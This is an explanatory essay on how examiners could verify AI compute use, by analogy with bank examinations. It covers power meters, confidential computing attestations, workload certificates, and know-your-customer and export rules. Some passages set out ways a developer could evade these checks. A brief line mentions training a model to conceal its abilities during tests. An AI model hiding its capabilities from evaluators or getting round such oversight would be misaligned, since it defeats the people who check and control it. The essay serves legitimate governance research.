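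This works only if the false alarms are unrelated, and many wouldn't be. If the operator installs a software update or starts serving a new model overnight, thousands of chips may begin to look unfamiliar in the same minute. Pooling would remove the scattered errors but leave these shared ones. The shared errors would at least be few enough to investigate, and the operator's maintenance records might explain most of them. A job on fewer than 50 chips would also go unnoticed. Kimpson hasn't tested any of this, since he used one chip and never connected one probe to several.

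### One meter for the whole building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a simpler kind of pooling, in which a single meter where electricity enters the data center measures the combined power draw of all the chips. Their software looks for the regular swings of a large training run and follows them as they speed up or slow down, using a method first developed for sonar and later used to search for gravitational waves. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, provided each one averages the power over no more than half a second.

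The software detected at least 96% of five-minute stretches of openly run training and raised a false alarm in 1% of stretches without a large training run. A day has 288 five-minute stretches, so one building would produce about three false alarms a day, compared with 27,000 from separate chips. Combining a whole day's readings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, which would be about one every two years for one building.

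Those days were all simulated, however, because companies keep measurements of whole data centers secret. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and haven't checked it against a real facility. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the inference model. Real data centers may also contain other machinery or jobs with a regular cycle, including some kinds of inference, that could trigger the software.

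Some operators also smooth out swings in power use for good reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) warns that large swings can destabilize the electricity grid and may damage the operator's own equipment. Smoothing protects both, but it can weaken the signal that reaches the building's meter. An examiner would need to know what smoothing equipment the operator uses and might need a second meter closer to the chips.

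A building meter is also poor at measuring the size of training jobs. If the operator has permission to run small ones, the software will detect those too, but it can't tell how large each one is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation ran, so the total energy isn't enough to determine size either. The examiner would have to combine the meter readings with the chip counts and invoices used in compute accounting.

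The best feature of a meter is that someone other than the compute operator can own it. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) extends this idea by looking for training in measurements that electricity grid operators already collect. When one job runs at several sites at once, power use at every site should rise and fall in the same pattern, even if the sites connect to different parts of the grid. The grid operator could then notice a link between two buildings that doesn't appear in either building's records. It would hold that evidence for its own purposes, as Keystone's loan servicers did.

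### Training what?

Even if all of this works and the examiner establishes that a customer spent 90 days training one model on 10,000 chips, the model might forecast the weather, generate video or find security flaws in software. All three could produce the same regular swings and heavy traffic between servers. The examiner would know that the customer was training something large, but not whether it was cause for concern.

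A bank examiner learns much more from a loan's type. A mortgage for half the value of a house is safer than an unsecured loan to a restaurant, and the contract gives the amount, interest rate, repayment period and collateral. Banks can estimate how much safer the mortgage is because they have records of what happened to many similar loans. No comparable records connect types of computing job with later harm, so even a perfect classifier would sort jobs into categories whose risk is unknown.

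This comparison slightly overstates what bank examiners can detect. Misuse of computing is more like money laundering than a bad loan, and an examiner can tell little from a loan's terms about whether the borrower will spend the money on a crime.

The gap is at least as wide for inference. A company that answers customers' questions and a gang that writes fraudulent emails can use the same model on the same chips, and their power readings may be almost identical. *RouteScan* (2026) offers an early sign that more detailed readings might help. It studied a "mixture-of-experts" model, which is divided into sections called experts and uses only some of them for each token. It recorded how much work each expert did on harmful requests and on harmless ones with the same sentence structure. One statistical method separated the two groups fairly well, scoring 0.892 on a scale where 1 is perfect,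 but another left them largely overlapping.

That preliminary test covered only requests to one model, and it doesn't show that telemetry can identify a dangerous model in training. Readings this detailed would also be harder to defend in court as mere billing records. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the structure of models, and have reconstructed users' text from which of a model's experts were used.

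Baker and colleagues point out that even if an inspector proves beyond doubt that a developer followed a technical rule, such as staying below a certain number of operations, someone must still show separately that following the rule makes the model safe.

### Choosing which cases to open

Supporters of workload classification can reply that it only has to help the examiner decide where to look, not measure danger. Bank examiners select large new loans and loans to insiders for review before they know whether anything is wrong with them, and this is useful even though most of the loans turn out to be fine.

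An examiner can choose which customers to check mainly by how much computing power they rent. Heim and colleagues call size a "strong initial filter" because only a handful of customers can afford to train the most advanced models. They argue that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that take a lot of computing to train. An operator with thousands of customers might have three who each rent more than 10,000 connected chips. The examiner could ignore the others, then use the classifier to find out which of the three are training models and whether their declarations match.

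The error rates matter less when a flag leads only to a question. If the classifier wrongly flags one of three customers, an official spends a few days reading that customer's explanation. That is a reasonable use of time for a check on the most powerful models, but the same error would be unacceptable if the flag were treated as proof that the customer had broken the law. Kimpson suggests treating a flag like an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

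The filter misses harmful work that uses little computing. Someone can fine-tune a finished model on a modest dataset, or use it to commit fraud, without renting a large cluster. The threshold would also need regular revision, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A rule that selected the right three customers in 2026 might miss a customer training an equally capable model a few years later.

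The closer review also needs evidence to examine. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could check which data or code a job had used without access to the customer's files. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes one way to provide that access. Devices on the network would record the traffic between chips, and a separate, sealed computer system would re-run a random sample of the recorded work to check whether it matched the customer's declaration. Re-running a sample is much more like opening a sample of loan files than like reading a power meter. Customers could also support their declarations with signed statements from the chips. Without either method, an examiner who had identified the right customer would still have to ask it for its code and test results, or obtain a legal order for them.

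## What does confidential computing hide, and what can it prove?

Confidential computing encrypts a customer's code and data even while the machines are running them, so the operator can't read them. An examiner who obtains a legal order for them may therefore get nothing readable from the operator. The same hardware can also sign statements about the customer's work, so the customer could prove one fact to an examiner and keep everything else secret.

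Companies have long encrypted data stored on disks or sent over networks. But a model can't normally work on an encrypted prompt, so the computer has to decrypt it first. As Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026), the prompt sits in memory as plain text while the model is answering. Anyone who controls the computer could copy it during that time.

### How the hardware seals a job

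Cloud customers often rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. A program called a hypervisor creates each virtual machine and gives it a share of the real computer's memory and processors. The operator controls the hypervisor, which can normally read everything inside the virtual machine.

Suppose an AI developer wants to run a secret model on a rented server with one AI chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how current hardware protects it:

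1. The server's main processor creates a protected virtual machine with its own encryption key. It encrypts whatever that machine writes to its private memory, and the hypervisor never gets the key.
2. The AI chip starts in confidential mode and agrees on a shared secret with the protected machine. The two then encrypt the data that passes between them, because the operator could tap the connection.
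3. The protected machine sends the AI chip a random number. The chip returns an attestation, a signed report that contains the number and a set of measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The main processor signs a similar report about the protected machine and the software it loaded at startup.
5. A key server that the developer trusts checks the signatures and compares the measurements with approved values. If everything matches, it releases the key that decrypts the model.

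Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of software. Changing even one character of the software produces a different fingerprint. The operator holds only an encrypted copy of the model until the last step, after which the decrypted model exists only inside the protected machine and the AI chip.

In *What Is Confidential Computing?*, NVIDIA writes that even administrators with full system privileges can't read the data inside a protected machine. But Schambach and colleagues describe how an administrator of Kubernetes, a program many operators use to manage their servers, can open a command line inside the machine and read the data there. Their system prevents this by giving decryption keys only to an approved application and disabling the commands that copy its memory. An examiner who is told that a job is confidential should therefore ask who can log in to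 the machine running it.

### What the operator can still see

| Information | Ordinary rental | Confidential computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's name and payment details | Visible | Visible |
| Chips rented and hours used | Visible | Visible |
| Power draw | Visible | Visible |
| Amount of network traffic | Visible | Visible |
| Detailed measurements of the chips' work | Sometimes visible | Mostly unavailable |
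| Prompts and answers | Readable, but contracts usually forbid it | Unreadable |
| Code, training data and model weights | Readable, but contracts usually forbid it | Unreadable |

For most customers, the last two rows change little from day to day, because contracts already limit what operators may read and some customers encrypt their stored files with keys the operator doesn't have. But those keys don't protect data while an ordinary machine is working on it, and the contracts let the operator look when the law compels it. Confidential computing removes that option, which would make it much harder to investigate one suspicious customer, though routine examinations could go on much as before.

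The row on detailed measurements is relevant to compute accounting. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode switches off the tools that record what a chip is doing from moment to moment, because those records could leak protected data. An operator would therefore find it harder to measure how close a customer came to the chips' peak speed, but the ceiling on the customer's total operations would still hold.

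An examiner could still try to infer the type of job from its power draw, but would need reference recordings made in confidential mode. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a chip being used to answer questions drew 687 watts normally but 543 watts in confidential mode, because it spent more time waiting.

Encryption is a more serious problem for the proposal to record traffic between chips and re-run a sample of it, because nobody can re-run data recorded from an encrypted link. Baker and colleagues suggest that the customer could disclose the keys to a few chips under its own supervision, if the hardware allows it. Alternatively, they suggest turning confidential computing off during normal operation, but the customer would then lose the protection it wanted.

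Sometimes the AI developer can't see the work either. Kerner reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, now offers a service in which neither Cohere nor the cloud company can see a business customer's data. In an NVIDIA reference design, the model's owner holds the key to the model, while the business that supplies the data controls what goes in, what comes out and which telemetry anyone collects. Under such an arrangement, the developer's staff couldn't read prompts for signs of fraud the way a bank can check its customers' payments for money laundering, although software inside the protected machine could still filter prompts.

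### From one chip to a rack

Gu and colleagues studied the H100, part of NVIDIA's first generation of chips with a confidential mode. Their server held eight of these chips, but they could use only one at a time in that mode. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that the technology still didn't support jobs spread across several chips and was therefore better suited to small checks than to training an advanced model.

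That assessment relied on an older source, and newer hardware has made it out of date. Asad and Grunseid ran and trained models on eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips in one server, with the links between the chips encrypted. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 AI chips and 36 main processors in one rack and encrypts every connection among them. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported that the system had reached full production.

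A training run on 10,000 chips would still need 1,250 of the eight-chip servers or about 139 of the racks, and the connections between them are a weak point. Normally, a chip in one server can send data almost directly to a chip in another. On Asad and Grunseid's system, confidential mode blocks that route, so the data has to pass through both servers' main processors over a much slower encrypted channel. A newer standard for attaching devices to protected machines should remove the detour, but their system didn't yet support it. They showed that sealed training works within one server, but they didn't measure how much the detour would slow a job, so their results don't show how well sealed training would work across a large cluster.

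### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran each job twice on the same machine, once in confidential mode and once without it.

| Job | Chips | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions, unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering questions, adapted software | 1 | Under 1% in most tests |
| Answering questions with a large model, long answers | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Answering questions with a large model, long answers | 8 | About 3% |
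| Answering questions with a large model, short answers | 8 | About 14% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 10–13% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

Part of the cost comes from sending instructions. The main processor has to pass each one to the AI chip through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions at every step of writing an answer. The extra time was

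185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

on a step that normally took 4.5, so each step took about half as long again. Software that bundles its instructions together can avoid most of this delay. Much of the 34–39% loss had a related cause: the chip had to stop and wait while each new piece of the answer traveled back to the main processor. Adapted software removes that wait too.

The remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between chips, which reduces link speed by roughly 10–18%. Better software can reduce the traffic, but encrypting what remains still takes time. Training slows more than inference because its chips exchange results after every batch. With 8-bit numbers, the calculations should take less time while the exchanges stay about the same size, so the slower links matter more.

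If the 13% figure held for 10,000 chips, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days and use another 2.8 million chip-hours. That is a serious drawback for a developer racing its competitors, and the true figure could be higher because of the slow connections between servers. Protection slows question answering much less, provided that the operator has adapted its software. Schambach and colleagues measured 35–63% lower output on an H200, an older chip than the B200, running a small model. That is closer to Asad and Grunseid's results for unmodified software than to their best results.

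Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they report unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. They measured only speed and didn't test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

### Who uses it?

NVIDIA announced the general release of the technology in April 2025, according to its *Confidential Compute* page, and operators now sell it widely. In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a version that lets developers of advanced models rent entire servers in other companies' data centers and manage their own software. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing in some form, and that Cohere plans to add the new version to its service. Vast Data, which sells data storage and management software,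 launched a confidential computing service in September, according to Gillin's *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (2026).

These announcements show what customers can buy, but not how much computing they do in confidential mode. A list of users would include both a bank protecting customer records and a developer training its most advanced model, though an examiner would care far more about the developer. An examiner could ask an operator for the share of chip-hours that customers spend in confidential mode, with a separate figure for the largest customers. The operator could supply this fairly easily, because it knows which of its machines it offers in that mode.

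### Proving one fact about a hidden job

An examiner can already use an attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and in confidential mode, and to see which firmware it has loaded. A replica server like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme couldn't produce such an attestation.

The software's fingerprint is harder to use, because the examiner has to know which program it belongs to. Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs models in its sealed service, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak customers' data. Once an auditor has read the code and calculated its fingerprint, anyone can compare that with the fingerprint in an attestation. An examiner could use the same method to confirm that a machine is running a program that can only answer questions. The method would be little help with a general-purpose AI program, which may have the same fingerprint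 whether the customer is training a model or running one.

Baker and colleagues outline a more informative document, which they call a workload certificate. Suppose a developer declares that it will spend 90 days training a weather model on 10,000 chips. An examiner wants evidence that the declared code and data produced the finished model, but the developer doesn't want to reveal the code, the data or the model.

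The chips and main processors would first start up with system software that the examiner has approved and the developer can't turn off. When loading the job, the developer would declare that it is training and identify the parts of memory that will hold the model's weights and the training data. The software would check this declaration against the code and what the machines do. During training, for example, the weights should be part of the regular exchanges between chips, and at the end they should make up most of the data that leaves the cluster.

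The software would then sign a certificate linking the finished model to its code and data, which it could identify by their fingerprints. The examiner would learn that the model came from that code and data, but not whether the data was about the weather. To check this, the examiner could run a test program on the data inside a protected machine and receive only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The examiner wouldn't see the data, and the developer wouldn't have to see the whole test. A safety test of the finished model could work the same way.

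A dishonest developer could attack this scheme by hiding the weights of a different model in output that looks like weather maps, so the system software can't rely on the data's labels alone. The developer could also connect chips that lack the approved software and use them for unrecorded work. To prevent that, each approved chip could require a certificate from its neighbors showing that they run the same software.

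The simplest way for the developer to deceive the examiner would be to show the certificate for the weather model and withhold the one for another job. Baker and colleagues would use compute accounting to catch this. The developer's 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and each certificate would record how many its job used. If the certificates add up to 15 million, the developer has to explain the other 6.6 million. The chips could also count the certificates they have signed, or slow down until the examiner acknowledges receiving each one.

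| Part of the scheme | How far it has come |
| --- | --- |
| A secret key in each chip, and signed reports about its firmware | On sale |
| Encrypted links within a server or rack | On sale |
| A certificate linking a model to its code and data | A limited open-source version has existed since 2023 |
| Software that detects disguised models and data | Designed in outline, with the central problem unsolved |
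| Proof that the developer has handed over every certificate | Designed in outline |

Ansari judges that this kind of proof needs more research before governments could rely on it. One reason, the lack of support for several chips, no longer applies. The unsolved problem in the table is probably more serious, because a certificate based on a developer's own labels is little better than the declaration it was meant to check.

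### What the examiner has to trust

An examiner who accepts an attestation from an NVIDIA chip relies on NVIDIA at nearly every step. NVIDIA puts the secret key in the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the approved measurements and runs the service that lists canceled certificates. Intel or AMD plays a similar part for the main processor. This is like asking Keystone's loan servicers in that the operator doesn't control NVIDIA's records. But attestations from millions of chips depend on this one company, and a thief who obtained its signing keys might be able to make altered firmware look approved.

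Outsiders can't read most of that firmware. Gu and colleagues inferred its behavior by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver and by studying NVIDIA's patents. They still couldn't tell which of two security processors inside the H100 writes the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk pointed to one and the patents to the other. They concluded that this didn't affect security, since both processors are inside the protected area. Still, their uncertainty shows how little an independent expert can confirm about the code that signs the evidence. They also reported security findings to NVIDIA.

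Flaws in this kind of hardware are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Companies can fix many of them with an update, but not those in the hardware itself or in the permanent code that some chips run first. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data center chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost about $120bn at $30,000 each.

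Physical security matters too, because the machine that produces the signature is in somebody else's building. Researchers with physical access to a device have defeated protections of this kind. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's design doesn't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's packaging to probe the connections inside. Such an attack might expose the data in an H100's own memory, because that data has to be unencrypted while the chip works on it.

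This weakness is more serious when the technology serves as proof than when it protects privacy. A cloud company that broke into its own customers' machines would gain little and could lose its business. But a developer might gain a great deal from a forged certificate, and if it runs its own data center, it has physical access to the chips for years. Hardware secure enough for a bank's private data may therefore be too weak for an examiner who suspects the hardware's owner.

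Ansari argues that governments shouldn't wait for tamper-proof chips. A more realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering, combined with inspections, as nuclear inspectors use. An examiner could put seals on the servers, install cameras and open a random sample at each visit. These checks might well deter a company that could lose its license. They would be less reassuring in a treaty between rival governments, which can afford to take chips apart in a laboratory.

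Confidential computing also can't force a machine to produce evidence. The operator can always turn the machine off, and hardware can fail without any wrongdoing. A law that relied on certificates would have to state how many could be missing before the examiner treated the gap as a violation.

### Sealed jobs and loan files

A national bank can't lawfully withhold a loan file from its examiner. Under an equally broad law, a compute operator running a sealed job would still have only an invoice, some telemetry and encrypted data to hand over. The customer or its key server can decrypt that data, so the examiner would also need legal power over the customer, subject to the limits on forced decryption described earlier.

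Even a perfect certificate would differ from a loan file, because it covers only what somebody decided to check before the job began. An examiner can read the restaurant's file without knowing in advance what will matter, and might notice that the person who valued the building is the owner's brother. If the software checked only that the developer had trained on the declared data, the examiner wouldn't learn that the developer had also trained the model to conceal its abilities during tests.

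A signed certificate is harder to forge than a loan file. Keystone's executives allegedly forged documents, and an examiner reading a forged file might have no way to tell. As long as the keys and hardware are sound, nobody can alter a signed certificate without invalidating its signature. An examiner could therefore be more confident about a narrow fact, such as which code produced a model, than a bank examiner can be about most papers in a loan file.

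One version of Baker and colleagues' scheme would give the examiner something closer to a file. The system software would sign a log of the data it had used, and the examiner could test the log later inside a protected machine instead of checking everything while the job runs. If a new concern about the model arose months after training, the examiner could run a new test. The log would have to be selective, however, because Baker and colleagues estimate that recording all the traffic at one point in a cluster would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. The developer would also have to keep both the log and its key, and a rule requiring this would need a penalty for losing either one.

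## Can an examiner judge the operator's customer checks instead?

When a restaurant deposits $9,000 in cash, its bank can't tell whether the money came from diners or a drug dealer. Examiners who look for money laundering check whether the bank knows who its customers are, notices payments that don't fit, and reports the suspicious ones. They don't try to find out where the money came from. An examiner could judge a compute operator the same way, by how well it knows its customers instead of by what they are computing.

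### How a money-laundering examination works

US law requires banks to identify their customers and the people who own or control any corporate customer, assess the risk each customer poses, scrutinize risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

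Suppose the restaurant has deposited about $9,000 a week for years and then starts depositing $9,000 a day. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so someone may be keeping each deposit just under the limit. The bank's software should raise an alert, and an employee should investigate. The employee should then either report the deposits to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, or write down an innocent explanation, such as a second dining room.

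The examiner picks a sample of alerts and reads what the employee wrote. The examination manual that federal bank regulators share tells examiners to focus on how the bank makes these decisions, and not to criticize the bank for one missed report unless the failure was significant or the bank acted in bad faith. Examiners also check that the bank has a compliance officer with enough authority, trained staff, and an auditor who tests the system independently.

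Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for companies that rent out enough computing to train the most advanced models.

| Part of the examination | At a bank | At a compute operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Customer's name, address and identification number | Proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, tax number |
| Owners | Anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% | The same, and anyone to whom the customer sublets chips |
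| Purpose | What the customer expects to use the account for | A short statement of what the chips are for |
| Monitoring | Payments that don't fit the customer's business | More chips than the project needs, or signs of training when the customer declared inference |
| Reporting | Suspicious activity, to FinCEN | Customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government |
| Audit and staff | Independent tests, compliance officer, training | The same |

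The last row comes from bank practice, not from Egan and Heim's paper. The paper's high-risk signs include an unclear source of funds and a request for far more computing than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

The scheme would cover only customers who use at least about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, a level only a handful of models had reached in 2023. That would keep the cost down. By contrast, US financial institutions, which have to check every customer, spent an estimated $40.7bn on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

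Egan and Heim acknowledged that an operator can collect a customer's statement of purpose but will find it hard to verify. They suggested comparing the statement with the kind of cluster the customer ordered and the hours it used. This comparison is a cruder form of the automatic classification described earlier and has the same weaknesses.

### What happened to the 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to turn part of this into law. US cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identification duty came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting duty came from Biden's revoked order, which Heim and Egan (2023) welcomed in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* as the basis of a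 know-your-customer scheme. The department finished neither part. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that cloud companies still had no binding obligation to verify their customers in spring 2026.

For example, according to the article, this allowed Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, to use through Amazon Web Services Nvidia chips that it couldn't have bought directly. Reuters journalists, rather than Amazon, revealed this after finding it in Chinese procurement documents that the university's side had published for its own reasons.

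Renting the chips was probably legal. BIS, which enforces US export rules, had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore use one located in another country.

### The export rule of November 2026

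The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

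"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

For Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 each, the number is roughly 330 chips. For the earlier example operator with 20,000 chips, 760 would be under 4% of the total. Those 760 would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The export rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. It applies only to customers tied to particular countries, but the operator has to check every customer of that size to find out which ones have those ties.

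The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing 1,000 H100s between two linked buildings. But a customer could rent 500 from each of two unrelated operators whose sites aren't linked. The customer would have 15.8 million TPP altogether, but each operator would supply only 7.9 million, and neither appears to cross the limit.

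Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 that operators could address this kind of splitting by comparing their customer lists using private set intersection. This cryptographic method reveals only the names on both lists.

A data center's owner or operator also needs a license if, after the chips arrive, the center begins to supply that much computing to a covered company. Those already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. No one can yet say how well operators are complying.

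### Which answers can an examiner check?

| What the rule depends on | What an examiner could check | What depends on someone's honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and type of chips | Invoices, scheduling logs, a count on site | Little, if the customer and chip maker confirm the figures |
| Whether data centers are linked | Network plans, switch settings, where jobs ran | Links the operator sets up after the visit |
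| Customer's headquarters | Company registers, tax records, where the managers work | A nominal office with the real managers elsewhere |
| Ultimate parent | Ownership documents, foreign registers, source of payments | Private agreements to hold shares for someone else |
| Indirect users | Contracts with resellers, and the resellers' records | Resellers' accounts of their own customers |
| What the supplier knew | Emails, customer files, earlier warnings | Conversations that nobody wrote down |

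The evidence is good near the top of the table and poorer further down. Suppose a company registered in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and gives the operator a chart showing that a Singaporean businesswoman owns all its shares. The examiner can confirm that the operator asked for the chart and compared it with the Singapore register, but the businesswoman may have privately agreed to hold the shares for a company in Beijing.

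The source of the customer's money may be more revealing. At $2 per chip-hour, 90 days of rent costs about $4.3m. A new company with two employees must get that much money from somewhere, and its bank knows the source. An operator that sees only payments from the Singapore account may not know it, so an examiner might need help from a financial regulator.

Banks also have trouble identifying who controls a shell company. FinCEN was supposed to make this easier by collecting the names of the people who control companies registered in the United States, starting in January 2024. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country, so an examiner couldn't rely on that register to identify the owner of a Delaware company either.

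The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) noted in its May guidance that it has applied the ownership test to chip shipments since November 2023. Chip exporters should therefore have some practice with it, though a cloud company may be asking its customers about ownership for the first time.

US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and lets officials infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so not asking may not protect an operator. The new rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership. An examiner could therefore cite an operator for an empty customer file without proving that anyone knew who the customer was. Proving a violation would, probably rightly, be harder if the operator had asked sensible questions and received false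 answers.

One exemption still requires the examiner to judge what the machines are doing, which customer checks were meant to avoid. The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people. If a Chinese social media company rents 5,000 chips, the operator has to know whether they are recommending videos or training a language model. The customer's identity won't settle this because the same company may do both. The operator can ask the customer and check the answer against its telemetry, but recommenders also need training, so signs of training alone wouldn't reveal a mismatch.

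### What TD Bank wasn't watching

Even when identity checks are enough, an operator may fail to apply them. TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, had a compliance staff, monitoring software and written policies. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate program against it. The Justice Department said that from January 2018 to April 2024, the bank left $18.3tn of transactions unmonitored, or 92% of the total volume.

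TD Bank had excluded whole categories of payments from the software it used to detect suspicious ones. The excluded categories included most checks and all domestic transfers through the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670m through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023, and one of them gave TD employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

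An examiner who sampled only TD's alerts could have found that every one was properly investigated. To find the gap, the examiner had to start with all the bank's payments and ask which ones the software had checked. The same applies to a compute operator. In the earlier example, an AI developer rented 15,000 chips for 90 days and a bank rented 200. If the operator monitored only the bank, it would cover half of its customers but only 1.3% of its rented chip-hours. The examiner can calculate that share more easily than for a bank's payments, using the invoices, in an afternoon.

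However, a bank may not fix a gap after an examiner finds it. According to the Justice Department, TD's regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's monitoring, yet TD left it largely unchanged from 2014 to 2022. Egan and Heim describe a similar delay in the early years of the Bank Secrecy Act, which created the reporting duties. Regulators didn't enforce them from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. TD's penalties came to about $3bn, but they were imposed years after the unmonitored payments.

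### Following real customers through the system

Supporters of customer checks can fairly reply that TD shows how not to examine a program. An examiner can choose customers from the invoices instead of relying on the policy manual, and see for each one which documents the operator collected, whether it checked them against outside records, who paid the bills, and how it responded when the customer doubled its order.

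An operator may have only a few dozen customers that rent more than 760 H100s, so an examiner could read all of their files instead of a sample. No bank examiner could do that with TD's millions of accounts. The examiner would still need to sample smaller customers at random, since one large customer might have split its rentals across several small accounts.

The examiner could also set up a company with a hidden foreign owner and try to rent 1,000 chips. If the operator signed the contract without asking who owned the company, that would be better evidence of how well its checks work than a training record. Another test would use cases that outsiders have already discovered. After the Reuters report, an examiner could have asked Amazon what it had known about Shenzhen University, when it had learned this, and whether its software would recognize a similar customer.

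These tests can establish that an operator asks good questions and acts on the answers, but not how many dishonest customers give convincing answers. Banks' record with such checks is not encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the world's financial system. Besides helping authorities seize money, the checks deter some criminals and leave records for detectives. But even after banks have spent decades and many billions of dollars on these programs, an excellent examination report wouldn't mean that a bank had stopped most laundering.

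Compute operators have one advantage over banks. A launderer can divide $1m among a hundred accounts and still spend all of it, but a developer that divides 10,000 chips among a hundred small rentals will find it much harder to train one large model, because the links between the rentals are slow. The export limit of 760 chips reduces this advantage, since renting 760 chips under a false name is far easier than renting 10,000.

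### When the operator is its own customer

An AI developer that runs its own data center is its own customer, so it knows who is using its computers. It can also read all the code and data, unobstructed by the encryption and privacy rules that limit a cloud company, but it would have to decide whether to report itself.

Banks face a small version of this problem when they lend to their own directors. The loan officer knows the borrower well and has a strong reason to approve the loan. US rules require that the terms of such loans be no better than an outsider would get. At the example bank, which has $5m of capital, a director who wanted to borrow more than $250,000 in total would need approval from a majority of the board and could not take part in the vote.

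Those safeguards work because most of a bank's borrowers are outsiders, whose loans provide a standard for comparison, and most of its directors aren't borrowing from it. A developer that trains models only on its own machines is more like a bank that lends only to its directors. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep the same records for their internal computing as for customers, and left the details to later research. Those records would help, but someone outside the company would have to read them.

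METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something like this at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's work, while a single examination of a large bank can take 72 to 144 such weeks, by Michael Hsu's figures.

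METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the test scores. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, which an outsider could hardly have determined from a power bill alone.

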